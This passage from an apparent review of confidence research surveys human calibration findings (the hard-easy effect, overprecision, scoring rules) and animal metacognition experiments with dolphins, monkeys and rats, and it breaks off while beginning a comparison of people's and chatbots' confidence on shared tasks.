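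The weight w on the prior expectation is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose someone expected 5 points and finishes a hard quiz with the impression of having scored 1. With w = 0.2, they estimate their own score at 1.8. They know less about how other people did, so they might use w = 0.5 for other people's scores and estimate 3. They have overestimated their own score and still believe that others did better. This needn't be a mistake in reasoning, since discounting an unreliable impression is good statistical practice.

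Overprecision is harder to excuse. Moore and Healy calculated a range that each person was about 90% sure contained the true score, but it did so only 73% of the time. The figure was 55% for predictions made before a quiz and 86% for estimates made just after it. People were too confident at every level of difficulty, and Moore and Healy's theory doesn't explain why. But people whose estimates were further off did give wider ranges (a correlation of 0.54), so they had some idea of how much they didn't know.

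A confidence judgement about a single answer can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that the answer is right counts as both. Researchers mostly collect this kind of judgement from language models, so finding that a model is "as overconfident as people" doesn't show which error they share.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) showed this hard-easy effect in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, using 500 two-choice questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. Participants chose an answer and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. The study compared 12 untrained people, 15 who had earlier practised giving probabilities, and 8 who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff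 themselves.

Earlier studies had often called a question hard if many participants got it wrong, which exaggerates the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff judged difficulty by the question's content instead. Each question involved two numbers, such as two populations, and they counted it as easy if the larger number was more than about 1.84 times the smaller, which was true of half the questions. This separated easy questions from hard ones well, as participants answered 81.4% of the easy half correctly and 57.8% of the hard half.

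| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Mean overconfidence, in percentage points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Answers given as certain | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Rise in confidence ÷ rise in accuracy, hard to easy | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The last row would be 1 if confidence rose as much as accuracy did. The untrained group's confidence rose only about a third as much as their accuracy, and ten of the 12 were underconfident on the easy half. The experts adjusted their confidence more, but still too little.

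A group that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones will look well calibrated at some level of difficulty in between, because the two errors cancel there. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put that level at about 78% correct for the untrained group, 63% for the trained group and 58% for the experts. They therefore declined to call the trained group better calibrated than the others, since its test might have been close to that level by chance. The same problem arises if a language model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and people answer 60% correctly. The model could look underconfident and the people overconfident even if both adjust their confidence to difficulty in the same way.

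### How much of the effect is an artefact?

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argues that much of the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers choose questions and analyse answers. One cause is that the confidence scale stops at 50% and 100%. Someone who means to say 100% can only err downwards, and someone who means 50% can only err upwards, so random slips lower average confidence on easy questions and raise it on hard ones.

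Luck has a similar effect. Suppose a person is 75% confident on each of four topics and would be right 75% of the time on each in the long run. On a short test, they might by luck score 80% on two topics and 70% on the other two. The person would then look underconfident by five points on the topics that seem easy and overconfident by five points on those that seem hard, even though their confidence matches their long-run accuracy on all four.

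Measured overconfidence also depends on how the questions were chosen. Quiz writers like surprising facts, so their questions tend to be ones where a generally reliable rule of thumb, such as "the city I've heard of is bigger", fails. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from ordinary question collections with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both, but accuracy was 64% on the ordinary collections and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was nine points on the former and one point on the latter. When they compared only hard sets with the same accuracy, 65%, overconfidence was ten points on the ordinary collections and five on the random ones.

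They then corrected 17 of their own random samples for the effects of scale ends and luck. Before the correction, overconfidence was 6.3 points lower for each extra ten points of accuracy. After it, the difference was 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.7, which is compatible with no effect but also with an effect of more than four points.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), goes further and proves that almost anyone will show the effect. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so across a series of tests:

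cov(accuracy, overconfidence) = cov(accuracy, confidence) − var(accuracy)

The result is negative (the hard-easy effect) whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. This is true of someone who rates at random, and also of someone whose every probability is exactly right, since luck changes their score but not their confidence. Merkle concludes that nothing about how people form their confidence can be inferred from finding the effect.

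The proof concerns whether the effect appears, but the effect's size can still be informative. Luck would typically move one person's score on 250 questions by about three percentage points, while Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's easy and hard halves differed by 24. The ends of the confidence scale probably explain part of their result. Juslin and colleagues estimate that scale ends account for about 2.2 points of overconfidence per ten points of accuracy, and the figure for the untrained group was 6.3. If that estimate applies to this group, scale ends leave about two thirds of its effect unexplained. So the evidence that people adjust their confidence too little for difficulty seems stronger than the evidence that they are overconfident in general.

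### How much people and tasks differ

Most of these experiments were small. *The Confidence Database* (Rahnev, Desender and colleagues, 2020) is much larger, pooling 145 datasets with 8,787 participants and almost four million trials. Of the 4,768 people whose ratings could be checked against accuracy, 293 (6.1%) were less accurate when they were more confident. About a third of those had done fewer than 50 trials, scored close to chance or given nearly the same rating every time, which could explain their results, but none of this applied to the other 197. Some of those 197 results are probably still noise. Even so, people vary a lot in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and a comparison with "the average person" doesn't show this.

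Differences in efficiency are also large. *Measuring metacognitive performance*, a 2021 analysis of the same database, found a typical M-ratio of about 0.8 among people with at least 400 trials. But 2.4% of these people had negative values, which make no sense as a level of skill, and 4% had values above 1.5. Extreme values were more common in studies with fewer trials, which suggests that many are measurement errors.

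People's average confidence is far more stable than how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. In the six-day experiment that Rahnev analysed, agreement between days was above 0.86 for average confidence, even with only 50 trials a day. For M-ratio, it was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400. Results within a session are less clear. Rahnev found agreement above 0.83 between M-ratios from odd and even trials once there were 100 trials, while *Measuring metacognitive performance* found 0.6 or less in studies with fewer than 400. Either way, ranking a model against individual people would need a lot of data from each person.

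A human benchmark depends partly on who takes part, because stable differences in confidence can also be related to personal characteristics. *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence* (2026) combined four datasets with 1,447 people and linked underconfidence to gender and anxiety through different mechanisms.

The choice of confidence scale also varies by field. Memory researchers used a three-point scale in 48% of their datasets, and perception researchers in 16%. Only one of the 27 memory datasets had a continuous scale, compared with a third of the perception datasets. Differences in human confidence judgements between two tasks may therefore partly reflect differences in the scales used.

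### Where human confidence comes from

One theory is that people have direct access to the evidence behind an answer, such as the strength of a memory, and simply read their confidence off it. The ideal observer in signal detection theory works this way. Another is that people infer their confidence from cues that usually go with being right. The psychologist Asher Koriat sorted these cues into three kinds in 1997, in work on how people predict what they will remember:

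- Intrinsic cues are properties of the material. The pair "bread–butter" looks easier to remember than "bread–cloud".
- Extrinsic cues are the conditions of learning, such as having studied the pair three times and not once.
- Mnemonic cues come from the person's own experience of thinking, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind.

Mnemonic cues can mislead. In 1993 Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay had people read a list of words before a general-knowledge test. Some of the words were plausible but wrong answers to questions on the test, such as "Hickok" for Buffalo Bill's surname (Cody). Reading these words made people give them as answers more often, faster and with more confidence. The words came to mind easily because people had just read them, and people took that ease as a sign that they knew the answer. This is hard to explain if confidence simply reflects the strength of the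 evidence, unless having recently read a word counts as evidence.

In the pooled data, people were more confident in answers they gave faster, with an average correlation of −0.24 between confidence and response time. This fits the idea that people use speed as a cue when judging their confidence. But strong evidence would also make people faster and more confident, so we can't tell from this correlation which theory is right.

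Koriat's self-consistency model describes how people might become confident in a choice between two answers. A person thinks of a few considerations, picks the answer that most of them favour, and is more confident the more the considerations agree. People in the same culture draw on largely the same pool of considerations. Suppose 70% of the pool favours answer A, and each person draws seven considerations at random. About 87% of people will choose A, with an average of 74% of their considerations supporting it. The other 13% will choose B, with an average of 61% supporting it. Those who choose A will therefore be more confident on average, whether or not A is right.

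In 16 experiments with two-choice questions from several fields, Koriat (2018) found that higher confidence went with correct answers on questions that most people got right, but with wrong answers on questions that most people got wrong. For example, if most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will tend to be surer than those who know it isn't. Koriat argues that people seem good at telling when they are right largely because most questions about the world are ones that most people get right.

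The mix of questions can change how good human confidence looks. On a test made up entirely of popular misconceptions, people could score an AUROC2 below 0.5, and a model that rated its confidence at random would then beat them. Such a test would show little about how useful people's confidence is on other questions.

### Feedback, training and pay

Training can improve calibration quickly, perhaps because people only have to change the numbers they use. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest that people can tell fairly well which answers are likely to be right, and that the main difficulty is turning this feeling into a probability. As evidence, they cite a training programme that gave people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Almost all the improvement came after the first session.

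*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that the improvement from training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of people used probabilities well on some tasks before any training. The later test with 500 questions supports the idea that training mostly shifts the numbers people give. The group trained in this programme rarely claimed certainty when they were wrong, but they were no better than untrained people at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the questions.

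Knowing about overconfidence can also make people underconfident. All eight experts in the later test were underconfident, whereas similar staff at a research institute, who knew nothing about calibration, had earlier been severely overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the experts were so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected.

Other remedies have worked less well. Koriat and colleagues reduced overconfidence by asking people to write down reasons against their answers, but Sieck (2007) notes that later researchers had difficulty repeating the result. Moore and Healy tried money. They paid people for their predictions by this rule:

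payment in dollars = 1 + 2 × (probability given to the true score) − (sum of the squares of all 11 probabilities)

If a person believes that score i has probability qᵢ and reports pᵢ, the expected payment is 1 + Σqᵢ² − Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)². This is highest when every pᵢ equals qᵢ, so people maximize their expected payment by reporting their true beliefs. People also saw their true scores after every quiz. Their overestimation on hard quizzes fell from 1.15 points in the first three quizzes to 0.63 in the last three, but there was no statistically reliable trend over the 18 rounds. That fits Moore and Healy's theory, because someone who already makes the best use of a rough impression has little to gain from trying harder.

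Asking people how confident they are can change what researchers are trying to measure. In experiments with reasoning puzzles, *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* found that giving confidence ratings affected how people did on the puzzles, and traced this to repeatedly seeing the word "confident". People, like language models, can therefore be sensitive to the wording of a prompt.

### When miscalibration is sensible

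Reports that look miscalibrated may be a reasonable response to what is at stake. Suppose a laboratory repeats every test unless the technician marks the result as "sure". Skipping an unnecessary repeat saves £10, and acting on a wrong result costs £190. With p as the chance that the result is right, marking it as "sure" is worthwhile only if:

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 190

This means marking a result only when it is more than 95% likely to be right, so a technician who follows the rule will leave many results unmarked that are 90% likely to be right. This policy costs the laboratory least, though someone who sees only the marks and the answer key might call it underconfident.

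Scoring rules can distort numerical reports in the same way. Suppose a quiz adds the stated percentage to a player's score for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. A player who believes an answer is 60% likely to be right expects to gain 12 points by saying "60%" and 20 by saying "100%". The best strategy is therefore to say "100%" for any answer that is more likely right than wrong. A player who did this would look very overconfident, even if they knew exactly how likely each answer was to be right.

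Brian Maniscalco, Lucie Charles and Megan Peters used signal detection theory in 2024 to argue that the best dividing line between low and high confidence depends on the observer's goal. The line that earns the most reward can differ from the one that best matches confidence to accuracy. Most experiments don't tell people how a wrong "90%" will be penalised. Participants may have their own goals, such as not looking foolish, and a language model may have picked up quite different habits in training. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to state the same payoffs to both and check that both respond to them.

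### People as a benchmark

A model that matches people may match their errors too. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained group called 22% of its answers certain and got 15% of those wrong. Their expert group was nearly always right when certain but underconfident about most of its other answers. A model that behaved like either group could count as "human-level", and the two groups' overall calibration scores were almost the same.

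A model whose confidence judgements differ from people's might be doing worse than they do or avoiding one of their mistakes, and human data alone can't show which. Researchers therefore need a standard of correctness alongside the human one. For probabilities, they can use the answer key. For ratings, they can use the best separation of right from wrong answers that the respondent's accuracy allows. When errors carry stated penalties, they can use the policy that minimises those penalties.

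People are still useful for comparison because researchers have studied in detail where their confidence judgements succeed and fail, which they have not yet done for a newly released model. If a model's confidence rises too little on easy questions, or goes wrong on popular misconceptions, researchers already have several explanations to test and artefacts to rule out. But the human evidence is most detailed for perceptual tasks, whereas language models mostly answer questions in words. Of the 145 datasets in the Confidence Database, 89 are about perception and only 16 are in its "cognitive" category. The evidence on general knowledge rests more on older studies, some with as few as a dozen untrained people, so researchers making a new comparison should collect human answers to the same questions.

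## How is confidence measured in animals that cannot report it?

Researchers infer an animal's confidence from tasks that reward it for acting differently when it is sure and when it is unsure. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) sets out what such a task needs. The animal must do something that can go right or wrong, its success must vary from trial to trial, and it must have a second response that might reveal how it judges the first. Researchers then check whether the second response is related to success on the first, for example whether the animal skips the questions it would have got wrong. Monkeys, dolphins and rats have passed tests of this kind, but pigeons have not done so reliably. Most of the disagreement in this field is about what the animals are responding to when they pass, which the tests do not settle.

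### Skipping a hard trial

In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such experiment, with a bottlenose dolphin. The dolphin learned to press a left paddle for a tone of exactly 2,100 Hz and a right paddle for any lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. It made more mistakes as the tones got closer to 2,100 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with an easy one (a 1,200 Hz tone). The dolphin rarely pressed this paddle after low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz.

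A person who chose the third paddle on hard trials might say they felt unsure. But the hard trials always used tones near 2,100 Hz, so the dolphin could have learned that those tones often go unrewarded and that the third paddle brings more reward after them, just as it learned what the other two paddles were for. The psychologist Mike Le Pelley and the philosopher Peter Carruthers have both raised similar objections to the claim that animals monitor their own uncertainty.

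Hampton puts the objection in terms of private cues, which only the subject has, and public cues, which others can also observe. A psychologist who wants to know whether they remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book has to search their own memory. But a friend who knows their job could judge about as well as they could whether they can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. An animal that relies on public cues may skip the right trials without consulting its own state of knowledge.

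Besides introspection, Hampton describes three ways an animal could pass, and each has its own control:

| What the animal may be using | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli or conditions that have gone badly before | Tones near 2,100 Hz, long delays | Change the stimuli or the task and see whether the behaviour carries over at once |
| Its own hesitation | Looking back and forth between two pictures | Ask for the judgement before the test appears |
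| Competition between responses | No answer comes quickly, which leaves time to press "skip" | Offer the skip option before or after the test |

This experiment doesn't rule out any of the three explanations, because the dolphin's third paddle was available at the same time as the other two and each trial's difficulty depended only on the tone.

### Deciding before the test appears

An experiment published by Hampton in 2001 deals with two of them. Two rhesus monkeys studied a picture on a touchscreen, then waited through a delay in which they often forgot it. On two thirds of trials, the monkey then chose between taking a memory test and skipping it for a less preferred food. On the rest, it had to take the test. Because the monkey chose before seeing the test pictures, it couldn't have been reacting to its own hesitation over them, and skipping the test didn't compete with responding to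 the pictures.

The forced tests show what the monkey would score if it could not skip. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four pictures. On forced tests it will get 60% + 40% × 25% = 70% right. If it skips at random, it will also get 70% right on the tests it chooses to take, but if it skips whenever it has forgotten, it will get all of those right. Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on the forced ones. They also skipped more often after long delays, and *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* recounts that they still performed well at those delays when they could skip.

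A long delay is a public cue, and the monkeys could have learned that they do worse on tests after long delays. That would explain why they skipped more tests after long delays, but not why they scored better on chosen tests than on forced ones with the same delay. To score better on chosen tests, they needed some information about whether they remembered the picture on that particular trial. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys in later experiments also tended to skip the test when the researchers had shown them no picture to remember.

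Difficulty can also depend on something the test screen doesn't show. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five pictures in a row and then asked which of two had come first. The monkeys made more mistakes, and were more likely to avoid the test, when the two pictures had been close together in the sequence. The two pictures alone don't show how far apart they were, so the monkeys must have drawn on their memory of the sequence in some way.

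Other experiments test whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011), six monkeys kept skipping appropriately through a series of changes to the test. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* (Brown, 2015), monkeys first learned to skip hard perceptual trials and then carried this over to memory tests, where a rule such as "skip when the two stimuli look alike" would not have helped them.

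Some memories only come back when the animal sees the picture again, so an earlier judgement cannot take them into account. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) compared judgements made during the delay with judgements made at the test. The six monkeys were accurate at both times, but most accurate when a familiar picture was in front of them. That extra accuracy could come from the sense of familiarity or from the monkey's own hesitation, and asking early excludes both. An animal that fails when asked early may therefore be better at judging its memory than it appears.

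### Betting on an answer already given

*Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (Lak, Costa and colleagues, 2014) describes further weaknesses of tests with a skip option. Each trial produces either an answer or a skip, never both. An animal might also skip because its attention or motivation has briefly dropped, regardless of its confidence.

Betting avoids this problem by putting the confidence judgement after the answer. In 2007 Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures on a touchscreen, then nine pictures, only one of which had been among the six. The monkey touched the picture it thought it had seen and then chose one of two icons. According to the *Fox Hole* study, the high-confidence icon brought a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, while the low-confidence icon always brought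 a small reward. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors. They also transferred this betting from perceptual tests to memory tests, which makes it less likely that they had only learned which stimuli to bet on.

How often an animal bets high depends on what it wants as well as on how sure it is. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the high-confidence icon is worth choosing when:

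p × value of the large reward > value of the small reward

Suppose the large reward is three pellets and the small one is one pellet. An animal that values three pellets three times as much as one should bet high whenever its chance of being correct is above one third. An animal that is nearly full might value three pellets only twice as much as one, and should bet high only when that chance is above one half. If both are 40% sure of an answer, the first should bet high and the second should bet low.

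The same problem came up in research on people. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed in 2007 that bets placed after a decision measure awareness objectively. They reasoned that people who know they are right will bet high to make money, so researchers don't need to ask them what they noticed. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher objected in 2008 that people might also bet low because they dislike losing.

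Suppose someone can stake £1 or £2 on an answer, and wins or loses the stake. With a 60% chance of being right, they gain 20p on average from the small stake and 40p from the large one, so someone who cares only about average winnings should stake £2. But if losing a pound feels twice as bad as winning one feels good, each pound staked is worth 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, so £1 is the better choice. This person will stake £2 only when more than two thirds sure. A researcher who sees low bets on answers that are right 60% of the time might conclude that the person doesn't know they are doing better than chance, when they do know and dislike losing.

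This objection applies more to the level of confidence that bets imply than to how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who dislikes losing will bet high less often, but their high bets can still fall mostly on correct answers. If the dislike is so strong that nearly all bets are low, sensitivity also becomes hard to measure, because there are too few high bets to compare with the low ones. Changing the payoffs can help, but the right payoffs depend on how each animal values rewards and effort, which the researcher doesn't know in advance.

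### Waiting for a delayed reward

The time an animal will wait for a reward is a bet of variable size that its choice was correct. Adam Kepecs and colleagues reported in 2008 that rats were willing to wait longer when a model of confidence predicted that they would be more confident in their choice. Lak and colleagues developed this into a full test with ten rats.

Each rat put its snout into a central port and smelled a mixture of two odours, then went to a port on the left or right depending on which odour was stronger. The mixtures ranged from an easy 80:20 to an impossible 50:50. If the rat chose correctly, it received a drop of water after a delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. If it chose wrongly, no water came, and the rat eventually gave up and started a new trial. The water ended the wait on most correct trials, so the researchers withheld it on 10% to 15% of them to measure how long the rat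 would wait.

The longer a rat waits in vain, the likelier it is that it chose wrongly. It does best by leaving once the reward it can expect from another moment of waiting falls below what it could earn by starting again. For the delays in this experiment, the best waiting time is:

waiting time = τ × ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ]

C is the rat's confidence that it chose correctly, and κ is the average rate at which it can earn rewards by moving on. The constant τ, here 1.5 seconds, sets how quickly long delays become rare. If a rat can earn one reward every 15 seconds, κτ is 0.1, and it should wait 6.6 seconds when 90% sure but only 3.9 seconds when 60% sure. If it can earn rewards elsewhere twice as fast, the waits shrink to 5.4 and 2.7 seconds. The difference between them is still 2.7 seconds, so a rat that is generally less willing to wait can still show differences in confidence from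 trial to trial. But a waiting time can't be converted to a percentage confidence without knowing how fast the rat could earn rewards elsewhere.

The rats' accuracy rose from chance on trials with the shortest waits to nearly perfect on trials with the longest. The rats waited longer after easy mixtures, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern. When the researchers compared trials with the same mixture, at intermediate difficulty, all ten rats were more accurate on trials with long waits than on trials with short ones.

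Lak and colleagues then used a drug to temporarily silence part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in predicting rewards, in four of the rats. Their accuracy and average waiting time stayed the same, but waiting time became a worse indicator of whether they had chosen correctly, because they waited less after correct choices and longer after errors. A general loss of interest in the reward would have shortened both waits. The effect also depended on where the drug went, since neither accuracy nor waiting changed in three other rats in which it had missed the region to the side.

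### Confidence as a probability

In the waiting formula, "confidence" means statistical decision confidence, which is the probability that a choice is correct given the chooser's evidence. As in signal detection theory, the percept, a noisy impression of the stimulus, determines the choice, and its distance from the dividing line between the options determines how likely the choice is to be correct.

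Take a small made-up case. A rat must decide whether a mixture contains more of odour A or of odour B. On a scale where zero means equal amounts, a weak B mixture is at +1 and a strong one at +3, while the A mixtures are at −1 and −3. All four are equally common. Noise shifts the percept by −4, −2, 0, +2 or +4, on 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 of every 16 trials respectively. The rat chooses B if the percept is above zero. Out of 16 trials with each B mixture, the percepts are:

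| Percept | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 | +7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak B (+1) | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong B (+3) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Confidence in the choice | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |

The two A mixtures are the mirror image of the B mixtures. A percept of +1 therefore comes from a B mixture twice as often as from an A mixture, so choosing B is right two times in three. At +3 the ratio is 10 to 1. Only a B mixture can produce a percept of +5 or above.

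When the rat is right, a stronger mixture means higher confidence, because it pushes the percept further from zero on the correct side. Average confidence on correct trials is 0.79 for weak mixtures and 0.87 for strong ones. When the rat is wrong, a stronger mixture means lower confidence, because noise can push its percept only slightly past zero, where the rat isn't very sure. Average confidence on errors is 0.72 for weak mixtures and 0.67 for strong ones. On a graph, the confidence lines for correct and wrong choices spread apart as the mixture gets stronger, which researchers call the folded-X pattern.

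The folded X matters for the objection about public cues. A rat that had only learned that some mixtures are rarely rewarded would wait equally long after correct and wrong choices on the same mixture. The rats in the waiting experiment instead showed the folded X pattern, waiting longer after correct choices and giving up sooner after errors as the mixtures got easier. Their waiting time must therefore have depended on something that varied from trial to trial while the mixture stayed the same.

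The example also produces the hard-easy effect. On weak mixtures the rat is right 69% of the time with an average confidence of 76%, and on strong ones it is right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. This happens because the rat doesn't know which trials are hard, even though each confidence value in the table exactly matches its accuracy over all the trials on which that value occurs.

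### Do people's reports follow the same pattern?

*Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence* (Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs, 2016) tested this with explicit ratings. Five people heard a separate stream of clicks in each ear, judged which was faster, and rated their confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5. The click rates ranged from 50 a second in both ears to 65 in one and 35 in the other. Over 22,427 trials, as the evidence got stronger, confidence rose on correct choices and fell on errors.

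When the two streams were equally fast, people were right half the time but gave an average rating of about 3, the middle of the scale. The theory predicts this apparent overconfidence. With no real evidence, noise alone pushes the percept to one side. If all levels of difficulty from hopeless to easy are equally common, the resulting confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75.

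Another 27 people did a task closer to those that language models usually do. They saw the names of two countries and chose the one with the larger population, without learning whether they were right. The strength of the evidence was the ratio between the two populations. The folded X appeared again, although people were right only 78.6% of the time when they gave the highest confidence rating.

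Sanders and colleagues used ratings instead of bets partly to avoid the effects of attitudes to risk. But the ratings only partly matched the theoretical values. On an index where 1 means the ratings follow the theory exactly and 0 means they are random, the five people in the click task scored between 0.49 and 0.72.

People's explicit confidence reports and rats' waiting times respond in the same way to the strength of the evidence and to whether the choice was correct. Sanders had also found earlier that people's waiting times correlated with their stated confidence, which links the two measures in the same individuals. Together these results make a fairly good case for treating waiting time as a measure of confidence, though they don't show that the rat has the feeling a person describes with a "4".

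They also don't show that either species calculates probabilities. In the made-up example, a rat whose waiting time was proportional to the percept's distance from zero would also produce a folded X, without working out a probability. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* makes a related criticism of the click experiment, that it cannot determine whether people's confidence follows the rules of probability.

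Nor must good confidence judgements take this shape. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, showed that the pattern depends on the chooser not knowing how strong the stimulus is. If the rat in the example could tell weak mixtures from strong ones, the average confidence of an ideal chooser would be:

| | Weak mixture | Strong mixture |
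|---|---|---|
| Correct, strength unknown | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Wrong, strength unknown | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Correct, strength known | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, strength known | 0.64 | 0.80 |

If the rat knows how strong the mixture is, its confidence rises with strength on errors too, because it knows that it is usually right about strong mixtures. This could be one reason the folded X pattern isn't universal. Sanders and colleagues mention an experiment in which people indicated their choice and confidence with a single eye movement. As the evidence got stronger, confidence on errors fell for some people and rose for others. Their own explanation is that people were still receiving evidence while they formed their confidence. The absence of a folded X is therefore only weak evidence that behavior doesn't reflect confidence, even though its presence is good evidence against a simple rule about stimuli.

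### An M-ratio for monkeys

Waiting times can also be analysed with the same statistics as human ratings. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports M-ratios for four rhesus monkeys on two tasks. In the perception task, a monkey picked the sharper or the blurrier of two pictures. In the memory task, it watched a four-second video and picked which of two frames had come earlier. In both tasks, it had to keep its hand on the chosen picture for a random time between 5.25 and 11.25 seconds to earn water. Each monkey did each task on at least 20 days, with about 100 trials a day.

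M-ratio needs at least two levels of confidence, so the researchers counted a trial as high confidence if the monkey held on for the required time and as low confidence if it let go too early. All four monkeys had an average M-ratio reliably above zero in both tasks, which means they were more likely to hold on when they were right than when they were wrong.

The evidence is stronger for perception than for memory. Cai and colleagues randomly re-paired each monkey's answers with its confidence levels thousands of times to break any real link between them. The monkeys' actual M-ratios were higher than 94% to 99% of these shuffled scores for perception, but only 79% to 86% for memory. The memory result is convincing only when the four monkeys are taken together. A simpler measure of association gave clearer results for memory, with every monkey at the 97th percentile or above.

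The way the trials were split probably makes the M-ratios less precise. A wait of seven seconds counts as high confidence if the required time was six seconds and as low confidence if it was nine, although the monkey didn't know the required time and may have been equally sure in both cases. This adds noise that a direct rating wouldn't have, so comparing these M-ratios with the typical human value of about 0.8 would be unwise.

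Cai and colleagues also conclude that monkeys use largely separate abilities to judge their own perception and memory, because a monkey's M-ratio in one task didn't predict its M-ratio in the other (the correlation across daily sessions was 0.11). But Rahnev found that M-ratios were unstable from day to day even in people who did far more trials, so the correlation might be near zero even if monkeys used a single ability for both tasks.

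The experiment gives better evidence on whether hesitation serves as a cue. The monkeys were less accurate when they took longer to choose, so they could have used their own slowness to decide when to give up. In the comparison of the two tasks, however, the time they took to choose didn't correlate with how long they then waited. A correlation appeared only when the researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex with a magnetic pulse, which they did in two of the monkeys during the perception task. A pulse given a tenth of a second after the pictures appeared lowered the M-ratio without affecting accuracy or the average wait. After those pulses, slower choices went with shorter waits (a correlation of −0.20), perhaps because the monkeys relied on speed when better information was missing. A pulse given just after the choice had no such effect. As in the rats, the earlier disruption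 weakened the link between confidence and accuracy without impairing the choices themselves.

### What remains disputed

In 2009 Hampton thought that public cues might explain most or all of the evidence from animals. Hampton (2019) gives introspection a larger role, suggesting that some monkey behaviour relies on it. The newer experiments make several of the simple explanations unlikely, at least for rhesus monkeys. But each control removes only particular cues, and researchers can infer introspection only by ruling out the alternatives they have thought of.

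Even the folded X does not rule out one alternative explanation. A rat could learn from experience that percepts close to the dividing line lead to a reward two times in three, and that percepts further away nearly always do. It would then respond to the learned value of its own percept much as it responds to any other cue that predicts water. This explanation makes the same predictions as statistical confidence, because the learned value is the probability of being right. Some researchers would call this metacognition, since the cue is private and tracks accuracy, but others would reserve the word for an animal that represents its own choice as possibly mistaken.

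Brain recordings and inactivation experiments narrow the possible explanations for animals' apparent confidence but do not settle which is right. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues found that single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex signal confidence across different senses and behaviours. This is hard to explain if animals learn a separate habit for each stimulus. Lak and colleagues argue that reporting confidence and making the choice are at least partly distinct processes. They leave open whether the orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence itself or receives it from regions that handle the choice.

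An animal that bets low because it noticed its own hesitation would fail Hampton's test for introspection. Yet people seem to use a similar cue, which is how easily an answer comes to mind. If using such a cue disqualifies a monkey, it should count against many human confidence reports too.

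## When people and language models rate their confidence on the same task, who does better?

Neither is consistently better. Between November 2023 and March 2025, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same five tasks (*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, 2025). The chatbots were somewhat better on average at estimating their own scores, and about as good as people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The results varied a lot between models and tasks, and some depend on treating repeated runs of one model as if they were different people.

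| Task | Date | People | Chatbots | Confidence scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football: pick the winner of each NFL game that week | Nov 2023 to Jan 2024 | 502, about 50 a week | ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard, one run a week | 50–100% |
| Oscars: pick the winner in nine categories with five nominees each | 9 March 2024, the day before the ceremony | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 15 runs each | 20–100% |
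| Drawings: say what 20 quick sketches show | May to June 2024 | 164 | ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30 runs each | 0–100% |
| Popular trivia: 22 two-choice questions | Jan to Feb 2025 | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 100 runs each | 50–100% |
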